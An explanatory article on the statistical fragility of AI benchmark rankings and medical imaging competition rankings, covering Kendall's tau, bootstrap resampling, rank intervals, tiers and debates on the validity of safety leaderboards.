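# How fragile are the benchmark rankings used to judge AI safety and capability?

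## How a ranking is made and how its stability is tested

A benchmark ranking orders AI models by their results on the same test. The test, or benchmark, is a fixed set of items (questions, requests or scenarios) with a rule for scoring a model's answers. A published ranking is called a leaderboard. Some leaderboards rank language models, the systems behind chatbots, by capability, such as the share of programming tasks they solve. Others rank them by safety, often by how seldom they comply with harmful requests. Researchers also rank methods, for instance to find out which way of training makes a model safest. A ranking is fragile if its order changes when the data or method is altered slightly or replaced with an equally defensible alternative. Organisers of medical imaging competitions met this problem early, and their ways of testing for it also apply to AI rankings.

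People use these rankings to make different kinds of decisions. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) presents a safety benchmark from the nonprofit consortium MLCommons. Its top-level grade is designed for nontechnical users who must decide whether to release a system, buy it or permit its use, roughly as a laboratory, a customer or a regulator would. In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked for comments on draft testing guidance. Its notice, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, lists procurement specialists among the users of evaluation reports. Researchers also use rankings to claim a record, and funding bodies use them to assess progress, as *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) points out. A team choosing a safety method will look at comparisons like the one in *Safety Mid-Training* (2026),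 which scores training methods on several published safety benchmarks.

### From a set of requests to a list

Suppose a laboratory wants to rank six chatbots by harmful-response rate, the share of harmful requests that a model answers in a way that counts as harmful. The laboratory must first decide what the rate is meant to measure. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) calls this the measurement construct and advises evaluators to define it before running any tests. The guide, written mainly for capability tests, comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a ten-member network of governments. Safety in one exchange with an ordinary member of the public is a different construct from safety against a determined expert, so the two need different test requests.

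The next step is to choose the test items. For AILuminate, MLCommons hired companies to write requests in twelve hazard categories, from violent crime to defamation and specialised advice. Each request is a single message with no conversation around it. Another team could reasonably have collected long conversations instead, or written twice as many requests about weapons.

The laboratory puts every request to every model through a harness, the test setup that includes the prompt format, the order of any answer options, the way the software extracts the answer, and the model's settings. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026) compares four models on 9,415 Chinese-language queries, using each model's official chat template and default system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a user's message), with step-by-step thinking switched off for all four. Another evaluator could just as reasonably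 leave thinking on. Reordering the options can change a score even in multiple-choice tests, where an answer needs little interpretation, as *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) notes from earlier work. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science also wants evaluators to record which company served the model, because the same model may have materially different capabilities on different hosts.

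A judge labels each answer, and may be a person, a classifier or another language model working from a short instruction. The instruction in *Safety Mid-Training* is to answer "yes" if the response gives harmful, actionable help and "no" if it refuses, redirects or stays too vague, which leaves the judge to decide what counts as too vague. Labels also depend on small conventions. For example, *Who Judges the Judges?* counts an empty response as safe. Only three of its 37,660 answers were empty, so this had almost no effect on that comparison, but a model that often returned nothing would get a better safety score.

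The laboratory computes a metric from the labels, such as the harmful-response rate. *Raising the Bar for Chinese Adolescent LLM Safety* (2026) uses a judge that scores each answer from −2 to +2, and reports both the mean score and the share of answers below zero. The choice between these metrics can change which model ranks first. If model X scores +2 on nine requests and −2 on one, and model Y scores +1 on all ten, X has the better mean, 1.6 against 1.0, but a tenth of its answers fall below zero and none of Y's do.

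Aggregation is the rule that turns many scores into one. AILuminate pools all responses for its overall grade, so categories with more requests have more weight. An evaluator could instead weight all categories equally, or report only the worst category's score. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science says the choice should depend on the purpose, with a mean used for typical performance and a worst-case figure for assessing risk. If each request goes to a model several times, the evaluator must also choose whether to average the attempts, take the majority result, or count the request as failed when any attempt fails.

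The last step is sorting, which needs rules for ties and missing results. In medical imaging competitions, tied algorithms share the better rank, so two can both win, and organisers typically enter a missing result as a very poor one (Wiesenfarth, Reinke and colleagues, 2021, *Methods and open-source toolkit for analyzing and visualizing challenge results*).

If each of the six steps from items to sorting has two reasonable options, there are 64 ways to produce the list. Nearly all of them will give the same order if the models' scores are far apart, but if the scores are close, the order may depend as much on the laboratory's choices as on the models.

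### Kendall's tau

To find out how much an order has changed, one needs a measure of agreement between two rankings. The usual one is Kendall's tau. Take every possible pair of models and check whether both rankings put the same model of the pair ahead. Then

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in reversed order) / all pairs.

Kendall's tau is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for fully reversed ones. Six models form 15 pairs. If two adjacent models swap places, 14 pairs keep their order and one reverses, so tau is (14 − 1)/15, or 0.87. If the first and last models swap instead, nine pairs reverse and six keep their order, so tau drops to (6 − 9)/15, or −0.2.

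Tau counts every pair of models equally. A swap between first and second place gives 0.87, the same as a swap between fifth and sixth, but only the swap at the top matters to a buyer who takes only the top model. Tau can therefore be high even when the top model changes, so a careful report gives both tau and the share of trials in which the leader stays first.

Tau compares a ranking with a second one, which may come from another metric, another judge, or more data of the same kind. For example, *Don't Pass@k* (2025) takes the ranking from the largest available number of attempts per question as the reference and uses tau to track how quickly rankings from fewer attempts approach it.

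### The bootstrap, on 400 requests

Researchers usually don't have a second benchmark of the same kind, but they can use the bootstrap to imitate one by redrawing the benchmark's items at random, with replacement, many times. Suppose models A and B each receive the same 400 harmful requests. A fails on 20 of them by giving a harmful answer, and B fails on 26.

| | B fails | B does not fail |
|---|---|---|
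| A fails | 10 | 10 |
| A does not fail | 16 | 364 |

A's harmful-response rate is 5.0% and B's is 6.5%, so A leads by 1.5 percentage points. The ten requests on which both models fail and the 364 on which neither does don't affect this gap. It comes entirely from the other 26, on which exactly one model fails. The share of such requests, here 26 of 400, or 6.5%, is called the discordance between A and B.

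To bootstrap the result, an evaluator draws one request at random from the 400, records how both models did on it, and puts it back, repeating this until there have been 400 draws. Some requests will be drawn more than once, and a little over a third will not be drawn at all. The evaluator computes both models' rates on this new set, records which model leads, and repeats the process some thousands of times. The two models' results on each request must stay together because both models fail on some of the same requests.

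In this simple case a short calculation gives nearly the same answer. Each request scores +1 if only B fails, −1 if only A fails, and 0 otherwise. The average score is the gap, (16 − 10)/400 = 0.015, or 1.5 points. The variance of the scores is 26/400 − 0.015², about 0.065, so their standard deviation is about 0.25. Dividing by the square root of 400 gives a standard error, the typical size of the sampling error in the gap, of about 1.3 points. (Treating A and B as tested on separate sets of requests would give about 1.6.) A 95% confidence interval, a range built to contain the true gap in 95% of repeated samples, runs from about −1.0 to +4.0 points, with zero well inside it.

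A is ahead in about 86% of resamples, level with B in 4% and behind in the rest. Splitting the ties evenly, as Xu and colleagues do, raises A's share to roughly 88%. This is weaker evidence for A's lead than it sounds, because even if the two models were equally likely to be the one that fails when only one does, a split at least as uneven as 16 to 10 would occur about one time in three.

The same procedure can show a more stable ranking when the test set is larger. *Knowledge Index of Noah's Ark* (2026) reports a preliminary check on a knowledge benchmark of 899 items. On random halves of the test, the ranking of the ten best models had an average tau of 0.89 with the full ranking, so two or three of their 45 pairs reversed on average, and the leader stayed first in 94% of draws. The leader stayed first in every draw of nine tenths of the items, but this is weaker evidence because any two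 such draws overlap heavily. The test still could not resolve gaps under about two points.

All of this treats the items as a sample from a larger population of similar questions. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from February 2026, separates accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from accuracy across that population, and notes that two models can differ significantly on the first measure but not on the second. A buyer whose customers will write their own requests therefore can't take A's six-failure lead at face value, though someone who cares only about these 400 requests can, apart from any randomness in the answers.

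Resampling items also leaves some errors unchanged. Ghosh and colleagues list three sources of uncertainty in a safety score: the choice of prompts, the judge's mistakes, and the variation in a model's answers to the same prompt. They consider the judge's mistakes the largest. If a judge consistently misclassifies B's style of refusal as compliance, it will do so in every resample, and A's lead will look stable.

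### Leaving one thing out

A simpler test, called leave-one-out, recomputes the ranking once for each element, with only that element removed. When the elements are single requests, A stays first in all 400 trials, because it leads by six failures and removing one request can shrink that lead by at most one. Very few rankings on a sizable benchmark would fail a test that removes single requests unless the models were tied or nearly tied, so passing it proves little.

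Leaving out elements becomes informative when the elements are large. Suppose the 400 requests fall into eight categories, and one category contains seven of the 16 requests on which only B failed and none of the ten on which only A failed. Without that category, there are ten requests on which only A failed and nine on which only B failed, so B leads. The bootstrap would not have singled out the category, because it draws requests one by one. An evaluator can leave out a judge, a data source or one of the competing models in the same way. Under rules that average ranks, removing a model sometimes changes the order of the others, though it ought not to.

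### Rank intervals and tiers

A rank interval is more useful than a pairwise gap when a leaderboard lists many models. It is the range of positions a model could plausibly hold, given the uncertainty. We can get it from the bootstrap by recording each model's position in every resample and keeping the central share of those positions, such as the middle 80%. Xu and colleagues did this for the February 2026 leaderboard of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 programming tasks. Two of the 173 entries shared the lead at 79.2%. One came first in 30.5% of resamples and the other in 29.0%, while the third-placed entry came first in 26.4%. Both leaders had 80% rank intervals running from first to sixth place.

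A tier is a group of models that the evidence cannot put in order. Xu and colleagues propose going down the list and adding models to a tier as long as all their rank intervals share at least one place. For example, if four models have the intervals 1–3, 1–3, 2–4 and 4 alone, the first three share places 2 and 3 and form a tier, and the last starts a new one. But the third model could also plausibly be fourth, so the boundary between the tiers is less certain than it looks. On SWE-bench Verified, the leading tier had 13 members. It grew to 15 with 90% intervals, 24 with 95% and 29 with 99%, so a published tier means little without its confidence level. Models in the same tier may still differ in quality, but the test was too small or too noisy to order them.

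Ranks are hard to analyse statistically because they change in whole steps. *Finite-Sample Valid Rank Confidence Sets* (Chandra and Xie, 2025) traces the problem to league tables of institutions, which statisticians were criticising by 1996, and explains that the theory justifying the bootstrap for averages does not extend to ranks. The problem is worst when models are truly equal. Chance gives one of them a small lead in the observed data, and every full-sized resample starts from that lead as though it were real, so that model comes out ahead too often. *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026) measures the effect on simulated leaderboards. Plain bootstrap intervals contained the true ranks 98% of the time when no models tied, and 66% of the time when some did.

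There are two common repairs. Xu and colleagues draw only about 268 of the benchmark's 500 items, so that noise outweighs any accidental lead. The intervals may then be too wide where models really do differ. Neuhof and Benjamini instead test each model against every other, correcting for the number of tests. A model's best possible place is one plus the number of models significantly better than it, and its worst is the total number of models minus the number significantly worse. In a field of six, a model that is significantly worse than one rival and significantly better than two has the interval 2 to 4. In their simulations with ties, these intervals contained the true ranks 98% of the time.

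Some organisers already publish such figures. *Overview of SHROOM-Visions 2026* (2026) reports on a competition to detect false statements by models that describe images. Its final table gives each entry a rank interval and the probability that it outranks the entry just below. Among the top English entries, that probability was between 0.32 and 0.45, less than an even chance.

### Data, method and meaning

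A ranking is fragile to the data if a different draw of items from the same source would have produced a different order. Wiesenfarth and colleagues call the absence of this fragility stability, and they built two artificial competitions to show why a ranked list alone is not enough to judge it. Each had five algorithms and 50 test cases. In the first, they drew each algorithm's scores from its own non-overlapping band. In the second, they drew all the scores from a single distribution, so any difference between algorithms was luck. Both competitions produced the same final ranking, but across bootstrap resamples, tau was always 1 for the first and varied widely for the second.

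Adding more items fixes that problem, but it doesn't fix fragility to the method, where a different reasonable rule changes the order even though the data stay the same. Suppose model C has harmful-response rates of 1%, 1% and 13% in three categories, and model D has 4% in each. D ranks first by average rate, with 4% against C's 5%. But C ranks first if we rank the models within each category and then average the ranks, because it has the lower rate in two of the three. The two rules would give different orders even if these rates came from a million requests. Wiesenfarth and colleagues use "robustness" only for agreement across ranking methods. They test for it by computing the ranking under several methods, plotting each competitor's rank as a line, and checking whether the lines cross.

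The remaining kind of fragility concerns validity, which is whether a number measures what its publishers say it measures. Resampling cannot settle this, because a ranking can be stable without being valid. An alphabetical ranking of chatbots, for example, has a tau of 1 in every resample, survives every leave-one-out test, and stays the same under any change of judge, metric or weighting, but it contains no information about safety. A more realistic problem arises from the convention of counting an empty answer as safe. Under that convention, a system that returned nothing to any request would have a harmful-response rate of zero, and no model could rank above it in any resample or under any weighting of the categories. *Who Judges the Judges?* states explicitly that the "safe" label on an empty answer does not make the answer helpful, but a buyer who sees only the ranking has no way of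 knowing that.

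## What medical imaging competitions showed about rankings

Medical imaging researchers compare algorithms in open competitions called challenges. The organisers collect scans, ask experts to mark the correct answers, and release some of the marked scans for training. They score each team's algorithm on test scans whose answers the teams have not seen. Most competitions involve segmentation, which means marking the pixels that belong to an organ or tumour. Later papers treat the winning method as the standard for comparison, and prizes on some platforms reach €1 million.

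*Why rankings of biomedical image analysis competitions should be interpreted with care* (Maier-Hein, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2018) aimed to cover every such competition up to the end of 2016. It included 150 competitions with 549 tasks, each a separate problem with its own results. The median task had only 20 test cases. Organisers used 97 different metrics, about half of them in only one task each, and mostly gave no reason for their choice. They used ten different methods to combine several metrics into one final rank.

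Re-ranking algorithms requires their scores on individual cases, which are rarely published. Maier-Hein and colleagues therefore asked the organisers of all 14 segmentation competitions held in 2015 for their data, and 13 supplied it, for 124 tasks. The researchers kept 56 tasks and dropped the other 68, nearly all because they had fewer than three algorithms or only one test case.

### Three scores for the same outline

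The re-analysis used three metrics. The Dice score measures how far the algorithm's region overlaps with the expert's:

Dice = 2 × (pixels that both marked) / (pixels the algorithm marked + pixels the expert marked)

If each marks 100 pixels and 80 of them coincide, the Dice score is 160/200, or 0.8. A perfect match scores 1.

The Hausdorff distance measures how far apart the two outlines get. It is the largest distance from any point on either outline to the nearest point on the other, so a lower score is better. The 95% variant ignores the most distant 5% of points and takes the largest distance that remains.

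If an algorithm traces a tumour almost perfectly but also marks a tiny speck 60 millimetres away, the Dice score barely changes, because the speck adds so few pixels. The Hausdorff distance jumps to about 60 millimetres, though its 95% variant stays small as long as the speck accounts for less than 5% of the outline. A doctor measuring the tumour's volume could ignore the speck, but one planning radiotherapy might not, so an organiser could reasonably choose any of the three metrics.

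Maier-Hein and colleagues ranked the algorithms in each task by both versions of the Hausdorff distance. In one task, the algorithm that ranked last of ten by the original version ranked first by the 95% variant. An algorithm that draws good outlines but leaves occasional specks would show this pattern. This was the most extreme result among the 56 tasks, but the two metrics are closely related, and a reader of the final ranking would hardly expect the choice between them to matter so much.

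### Mean or median, and when to rank

Organisers must also decide how to combine scores from different cases. They can take the mean or the median. They can also aggregate first, giving each algorithm one overall score and ranking those scores, or rank first, ranking the algorithms on each case and averaging their ranks. An invented example with two algorithms and five cases shows how these choices can produce different rankings.

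| | Dice scores on five cases | Mean | Median | Average place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.90, 0.90, 0.90, 0.90, 0.20 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 1.2 |
| Q | 0.85, 0.85, 0.85, 0.85, 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 1.8 |

Q wins by the mean, but P wins by the median and by average place, because neither of those depends on how badly P failed on the last case.

In some of the 2015 tasks, almost every team changed place when Maier-Hein and colleagues changed the aggregation method. Kendall's tau, which measures agreement between two rankings, can be high even when the differences between them matter. In one such example from their work, tau was 0.85 between the ranking produced by ranking before aggregating and the one produced by aggregating before ranking.

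In the study's bootstrap tests, the winner stayed first more often when scores were combined using the mean rather than the median, and when they were combined before ranking rather than after. The mean did better partly because the median uses less of the information in the scores. If the scores are roughly bell-shaped, the median varies about 25% more from sample to sample than the mean.

However, a more stable ranking isn't necessarily a better one. *Extreme Cardiac MRI Analysis under Respiratory Motion* (2025) reports on a competition to grade the quality of heart scans. Rankings by Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, changed less under the bootstrap than rankings by accuracy, and the organisers counted this in favour of kappa. But they also had a stronger reason to use kappa, which is that it works better when some grades are much more common than others. The choice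 between mean and median in the example above should likewise depend on how much one terrible outline matters to a hospital.

### How often the winner stayed first

Maier-Hein and colleagues drew 1,000 bootstrap samples of the test cases in each of the 56 tasks and recomputed the ranking for each sample. They called first place stable in 21% of tasks when ranking by the Dice score, 11% by the Hausdorff distance and 9% by its 95% variant.

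These figures don't mean that four winners in five were undeserving. "Stable" here means that the winner stays the winner, and the methods section gives no cut-off, so the winner presumably had to come first in all 1,000 bootstrap samples. That is a very strict test, because a bootstrap sample of 20 cases contains only about 13 different ones, and a winner that came first in 990 samples would still count as unstable.

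Their results also show how open the contests were. When teams were ranked by Dice, 15% of the losing teams in the median task came first in at least 1% of the samples. The average task had seven or eight losing teams, so the typical winner had about one rival with even a small chance of replacing it. In some tasks, every losing team came first in at least 1% of the samples.

Leaving out a single test case sometimes changed the winner. This happened up to 16% of the time, and in one task two thirds of the losing teams could reach first place this way. In a test with only 20 scans, each scan is 5% of the test.

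There is less evidence on annotators, the experts who mark the correct answers. Only four of the tasks had markings from more than one annotator. Three had two annotators each and one had five, which gives 13 pairs to compare. The two annotators' markings produced different rankings in two of the 13 pairs by Dice, six by the Hausdorff distance and eight by the 95% variant. Tau never fell below 0.78 by Dice, but it went as low as −0.02 by the Hausdorff distance, meaning the two rankings were practically unrelated. Ten of the 13 pairs came from the task with five annotators, so these comparisons show that the choice of annotator can change a ranking, but not how often this happens.

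### Winning by leaving cases out

In the example above, P loses to Q on mean score because of one bad case. If P submits no result for that case and the organisers average only the results they receive, P's mean rises to 0.90 and it wins.

For 82% of the 549 tasks, organisers didn't explain how they handled missing results. Maier-Hein and colleagues tested how much a team could gain by leaving out its worst results. For each losing algorithm in turn, they deleted every result with a Dice score below 0.5, assuming a team could spot outlines that bad by eye without knowing the correct answer. A quarter of the 419 losing algorithms would have come first. In 9% of tasks, any team in the competition could have won just by leaving out these results.

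Ranking algorithms on each case before combining the ranks removes the incentive to omit results, because an algorithm with no result for a case takes last place on it. But this method also produces less stable rankings, and the study's preprint, *Is the winner really the best?* (2018), advises organisers to weigh the two problems against each other. Organisers who average the scores first can get much the same protection by entering a Dice score of zero for every missing result. This doesn't work for the Hausdorff distance, which has no natural worst value.

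Few competitions reported enough for readers to notice any of these problems. Maier-Hein and colleagues listed 53 details that a competition should report, and found that only 7% of tasks covered how the organisers handled uncertainty and 6% mentioned a statistical test. Even a statistical test would not have shown whether a ranking was stable. The researchers found tasks in which the winner beat the runner-up by a highly significant margin but the bootstrap ranking still varied a lot, and other tasks with the opposite pattern.

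### Which rankings held up later

Some of the same researchers then built challengeR, a free software package that runs these checks and plots the results. Wiesenfarth and colleagues, who published it in 2021, noted that 27% of the competitions with published papers had reported only final ranks or summary figures. *Beyond Benchmarks of IUGC* (2026), on a competition to take measurements from fetal ultrasound videos, uses challengeR to compare five ways of ranking the same entries.

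Some rankings pass these checks easily. *CrossMoDA 2021 challenge* describes a competition to segment the inner ear and a tumour of the hearing nerve. The winner came first in all 1,000 bootstrap samples, and the median tau was 1. *The Medical Segmentation Decathlon* (Antonelli, Reinke and colleagues, 2022) describes a competition with 19 teams and ten tasks, three of which the organisers kept secret while the teams developed their methods. One method, nnU-Net, came first in nearly every task and bootstrap sample, and the median tau on the secret tasks ranged from 0.92 to 0.99. Over the next two years, nnU-Net won 33 of the 53 further segmentation tasks it was entered in. This is better evidence than any bootstrap, because the later tasks used new data and mostly new opponents. Lower in the Decathlon ranking, one team's rank ranged from 2nd to 18th depending on the body part.

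Other winners were less secure. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026) covers a competition to find early cancerous changes in the gullet. The official metric was the share of alarms that are correct when an algorithm catches 90% of the lesions. By that metric, the winner came first in 60% of bootstrap samples and the runner-up in 30%. By a related metric that covers all alarm settings, the runner-up came first in 58% of samples and a third team in 40%. In *Towards Brain MRI Foundation Models for the Clinic* (2026), the organisers advise readers to rely on tiers instead of exact places. In one of the competition's two tracks, a different team led each of the three tasks, and no team was in the top tier for all of them.

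In the MARIO competition, the top ranks were secure but the middle ranks were uncertain. Zeghlache, Brahim and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Learning for Retinal Degeneration Assessment*, describe how 12 finalists analysed eye scans of patients with macular degeneration, a disease that destroys central vision. One task was to decide whether the disease had changed between two visits, and the other was to predict its course over the next three months from a single visit. The main test set contained thousands of image pairs but only 34 patients, all from Brest in France. The organisers resampled whole patients because images of the same patient resemble one another and so are not independent evidence.

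The winner scored 0.491 (95% interval 0.474 to 0.507) and the runner-up scored 0.453 (0.439 to 0.468). Since the intervals don't overlap, the organisers consider the order of the top two well founded. Between third and ninth place, the intervals overlapped so much that the order meant little.

Even the secure part of the ranking depended on where the patients came from. On a second test set of five patients from Tlemcen in Algeria, the winner fell to fifth, and teams moved 3.2 places on average. Five patients are far too few to establish a new order, but the organisers found out why one team fell from sixth place to last. Its method needed complete three-dimensional scans, which the Algerian data did not provide, a problem that resampling the French patients could not have revealed.

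Another weakness of the overall score is that it gives 65% of its weight to the prediction task, on which no team did meaningfully better than a program that always answers "stable". The lead at the top was statistically significant, but it came from a formula with this weighting.

### How many claimed improvements are luck

Competitions have a common test set and a neutral organiser, whereas in ordinary research papers the people who run the comparison usually invented one of the methods in it. *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues, 2025) examined 347 papers from the 2023 meeting of MICCAI, the field's leading conference. Over 80% of them put the best method's results in bold, but only 13% of the papers on classification (assigning a label to a whole image) and 10% of those on segmentation backed their claims with a significance test. The median lead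 over the next-best method was 0.01 in accuracy or Dice.

For each paper with enough detail, Christodoulou and colleagues estimated the probability of a false claim, meaning the probability that the second-placed method is really at least as good as the first. This probability cannot exceed 50%, because the first-placed method did better on the test. Their Bayesian calculation starts from a neutral assumption about how good the methods are and updates it with the reported results.

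The calculation needs one number that papers almost never report, which the researchers call congruence. For classification, congruence is the share of images that both methods get right. It matters because it fixes the discordance between the two methods:

discordance = accuracy of A + accuracy of B − 2 × congruence

To estimate congruence, the researchers ran five types of model on 12 medical classification tasks and took the median, 67%. A paper might report accuracies of 81% for method A and 80% for method B on 500 images, the median size of a classification test set. With a congruence of 67%, both methods are right on 335 images, A alone on 70 and B alone on 65. Such an even split is weak evidence that A is better, and the probability that this claim is false comes out at about 33%.

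For segmentation, congruence is instead the correlation between the two methods' Dice scores, which shows whether they tend to do badly on the same images. The researchers took a typical value from the 19 methods in the Decathlon, which was also 0.67. They had to estimate the spread of the scores too, because many papers didn't report it. If a method leads by 0.01 on 62 images (the median number for segmentation) and each method's scores have a standard deviation of 0.1, the probability of a false claim is about 17%.

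The probability that a paper's claim was false was above 5% for 86% of the 43 classification papers and 53% of the 131 segmentation papers that reported the necessary figures. The evidence for these claims falls short of a common standard, but that does not make them all false. The probability was above 30% for 58% of the classification papers and 25% of the segmentation papers, which makes those claims little better than guesses.

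The assumed congruence probably makes the classification result look somewhat worse than it is. Two methods with accuracies of 93% and 92% must both be right on at least 85% of images, so a congruence of 67% is impossible. In such cases, Christodoulou and colleagues use the nearest possible value, here 85%, which implies that the two methods never fail on the same image. That is unrealistic, because several methods tend to fail on the same hard cases, as they did in MARIO. On 500 images, this assumption gives a false-claim probability of 28%. If both methods were right on 90% of images, it would be 16%, still well above 5%. The researchers reached the same conclusion when they repeated the analysis with higher and lower congruence, so the general finding is more certain than the exact figure of 86%.

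They calculate that a typical classification paper would need a test set at least eight times as large to support a lead of 0.01, and a segmentation paper would need one ten times as large. Some comparisons need even more images, such as the example with accuracies of 81% and 80%, which would take about 7,300 to bring the probability below 5%.

### What carries over to AI rankings

AI benchmarks are usually much larger than these competitions. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, and the Chinese safety comparison in *Who Judges the Judges?* used 9,415 queries. If every item were equally informative, going from 20 items to 500 would cut the sampling error to a fifth.

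But a yes/no safety label carries much less information than a segmented scan, whose score summarises thousands of pixels. Christodoulou and colleagues give the same explanation for why classification papers did worse than segmentation papers despite having eight times as many test images. When chatbots A and B each received 400 harmful requests, the difference between them had a standard deviation of about 0.25 per request. In the segmentation example with 62 images, it was about 0.08 per scan. The number of items needed to detect a given gap grows with the square of this standard deviation, so detecting a gap of 0.01 takes roughly ten times as many requests as scans. The 400 requests are therefore equivalent to about 40 scans, only twice as many as in the median competition. The comparison is loose, because 0.01 of Dice is not equivalent to one percentage point of harmful answers, but it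 shows that a few hundred yes/no labels are not a large test. For A and B, Christodoulou and colleagues' formula gives a probability of about 12% that B is really at least as safe as A.

AI leaderboards also tend to rank more competitors, and Wiesenfarth and colleagues warn that rankings become less stable as that number grows. A small language-model comparison shows the same pattern as MARIO, with places at the edge of the table more secure than those in the middle. In *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026), the bottom model stayed last in 99% of bootstrap samples, while the middle four each kept their place in only 27% to 48%. One of the models had results for just three prompts, so some of this instability was avoidable.

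The choice between mean and median hardly matters for yes/no data. If every model gives harmful answers to fewer than half of the requests, every model's median is zero, so nobody would rank them by median. The choice between ranking first and aggregating first also matters much less. If tied models share the average of their places on each request, the two approaches always give the same order. Under the rule common in medical competitions, where tied algorithms all take the better place, ranking first penalises a model more heavily for failing on requests that most others handle safely, which can change the order. Both choices matter again once an evaluator combines scores from several categories or uses a graded scale.

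Safety tests can also use scoring rules that resemble the Hausdorff distance. If an evaluator sends each request several times and counts it as failed when any answer is harmful, one harmful answer decides the result, just as one stray speck decides the distance. Averaging across the answers is closer to the Dice score. A model that usually answers safely but occasionally gives a harmful answer could rank very differently under the two rules.

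In AI benchmarks, the closest counterpart to an annotator is a judge. An annotator marks each scan once, before seeing any algorithm's output, so every algorithm is scored against the same marking. A judge of open-ended answers labels each model's output separately, so it can be too harsh on one model's style and too lenient on another's. Disagreement between judges could therefore change the ranking of models more easily than disagreement between annotators changes the ranking of algorithms, but only tests on AI judges can show whether it does.

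*Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations* (2025) describes a bootstrap that resamples the annotators' labels for each image, rather than the images, and ranks the models again each time. In eight of nine medical tasks, rankings based on average precision, a common metric, were more stable when the metric accounted for how much the annotators disagreed than when it treated each label as certain. An evaluator with several judges' labels for each answer could run the same test.

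Reference answers can affect AI rankings even without a judge. *RankShift* (2026) compares 16 models that convert images of document pages into structured text. Changing the format of the reference answers substantially reordered the models under one family of matching methods. When the researchers kept the format fixed and changed only how they matched outputs to the reference answers, tau between the resulting rankings ranged from 0.55 to 0.82, and 9% to 20% of model pairs swapped order.

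In AI benchmarks, the equivalents of withheld cases are refusals and technical errors, and their effect depends on the test. In a capability test, a model that declines hard questions scores higher if the evaluator averages only the questions it answered. In a safety test, a refusal is usually the right response and belongs in the score. The problem there is requests that produce no usable answer, for instance because the connection failed or the provider's filter returned an error message. Suppose this happens to chatbot B on ten of the 26 requests that it would have failed, and the evaluator drops them. B's harmful-response rate falls from 6.5% to 16 out of 390, or 4.1%, which puts it ahead of A at 5.0%. The order changes without anyone trying to cheat, whereas a team in a medical competition has to choose to withhold its bad results.

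## Three views on how far AI rankings can be trusted

Researchers who study AI rankings mostly agree that an ordered list alone can mislead, but they disagree about how much of it to trust. On the arbitrary-choice view, evaluators largely create the order through choices that could reasonably have been different. On the tiers view, large gaps in score are real and only small ones are noise. On the validity view, the scores often measure different things, so error bars can't make them comparable.

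### Evaluators' choices make the order

In *There Is No Neutral Harness*, Parupudi (2026) points out that a multiple-choice benchmark fixes the questions and the correct answers but not the harness, the software that runs the test. Some harnesses read the model's written answer, while others take the option that the model rates most probable. Both methods appear in published work, as do all the other variants that Parupudi tests, so no harness is neutral. Parupudi left out harnesses designed to trip models up, because the aim was to show that an honest evaluator, and not only an attacker, can move a score by choosing a different harness.

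A change that affected all models' scores equally would not alter the ranking, so Parupudi's argument depends on the premise that the changes fall on the items that separate neighbouring models. In a test of 12 models under 26 harnesses, neighbours were practically tied on the items whose results never changed, and each of four models came first under at least one harness. Parupudi concludes that "the order is not in the data".

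Parupudi claims only that the order of models ranked next to each other cannot be determined from one harness. The models may still differ, and multiple-choice tests may still carry information about capability. The argument depends on every harness being equally defensible, and Parupudi concedes that a reader who rejects probability-based scoring for chatbots would see a smaller effect.

Safety tests require evaluators to make even more decisions. In *Position: LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2026) find noise and bias at every stage of tests in which researchers attack a model, meaning that they try to make it break its safety rules. The result is usually an attack success rate, here the share of harmful requests on which a judge decides that the attack worked.

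Commonly used safety datasets contain only 100 to 500 requests, and researchers often test on a subset, sometimes as few as 40, without explaining how they chose it. If an attack works on 75 of 150 requests, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from about 42% to 58%. That range is valid only if future requests resemble the old ones, which are mostly short, repetitive, single messages in English. Some datasets include questions, such as ones about drugs, that not every developer wants its model to refuse. A defence will also look stronger than it is if its developers trained it on requests like those in the test.

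Small software differences affect the attack itself. Beyer and colleagues ran one attack on one model using several implementations that a careful researcher might have written. The success rate ranged from 71% to 85%, and fell to 47% without a system prompt. Competing attacks also often get different amounts of computing time or numbers of attempts, so one may look better only because it got more.

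At the last stage, most of these tests make the model choose the most probable next word every time. Chatbots in normal use vary their wording, so a model that passes may still sometimes give harmful answers. Judges also add bias. Beyer and colleagues compared two common judges on more than five million answers and found biases of up to 24% specific to particular models.

They conclude that these problems can sometimes make a fair comparison of attacks or defences impossible. They mostly propose standardisation, with larger datasets, shared software, matched budgets, several judges, and a human check of perhaps 100 answers for each new method. This would make papers much easier to compare, but it wouldn't answer Parupudi's point, because a shared harness is still one choice among many and could still determine the winner.

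### Large gaps are real and close calls are noise

Beyer and colleagues also give arguments against their own position. Small tests need fewer resources and are good enough when the effect is large. For example, 50 requests can show convincingly that an attack nearly always works. Machine learning has also advanced quickly despite flawed metrics, which suggests that such metrics don't prevent progress. However, a field can advance on noisy comparisons even if a buyer can't use any one of them to tell which of two similar models is safer.

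In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) gave an early statement of the tiers view, urging researchers to treat evaluations as experiments rather than contests for the "largest number". A gap between two models that is several times its standard error is hard to explain by chance, but a test has not established the models' order if chance could easily have produced the gap.

Miller invents two models, Galleon and Dreadnought, to show how this can change a decision. Dreadnought wins two tests by about three points each and Galleon wins a third by 2.5, so a reader who counted wins would choose Dreadnought. But only Galleon's win is statistically significant. It comes from 5,000 questions, while one of Dreadnought's wins comes from 164 questions and the other from 250 problems, each asked in ten languages.

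Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025), in *How Reliable Is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, ask which pairs of models a test can rank correctly, rather than whether its full ranking is reliable. A small test may order a strong and a weak model correctly nearly every time, yet often misorder two similar ones. Kendall's tau doesn't show this difference because it counts all pairs equally.
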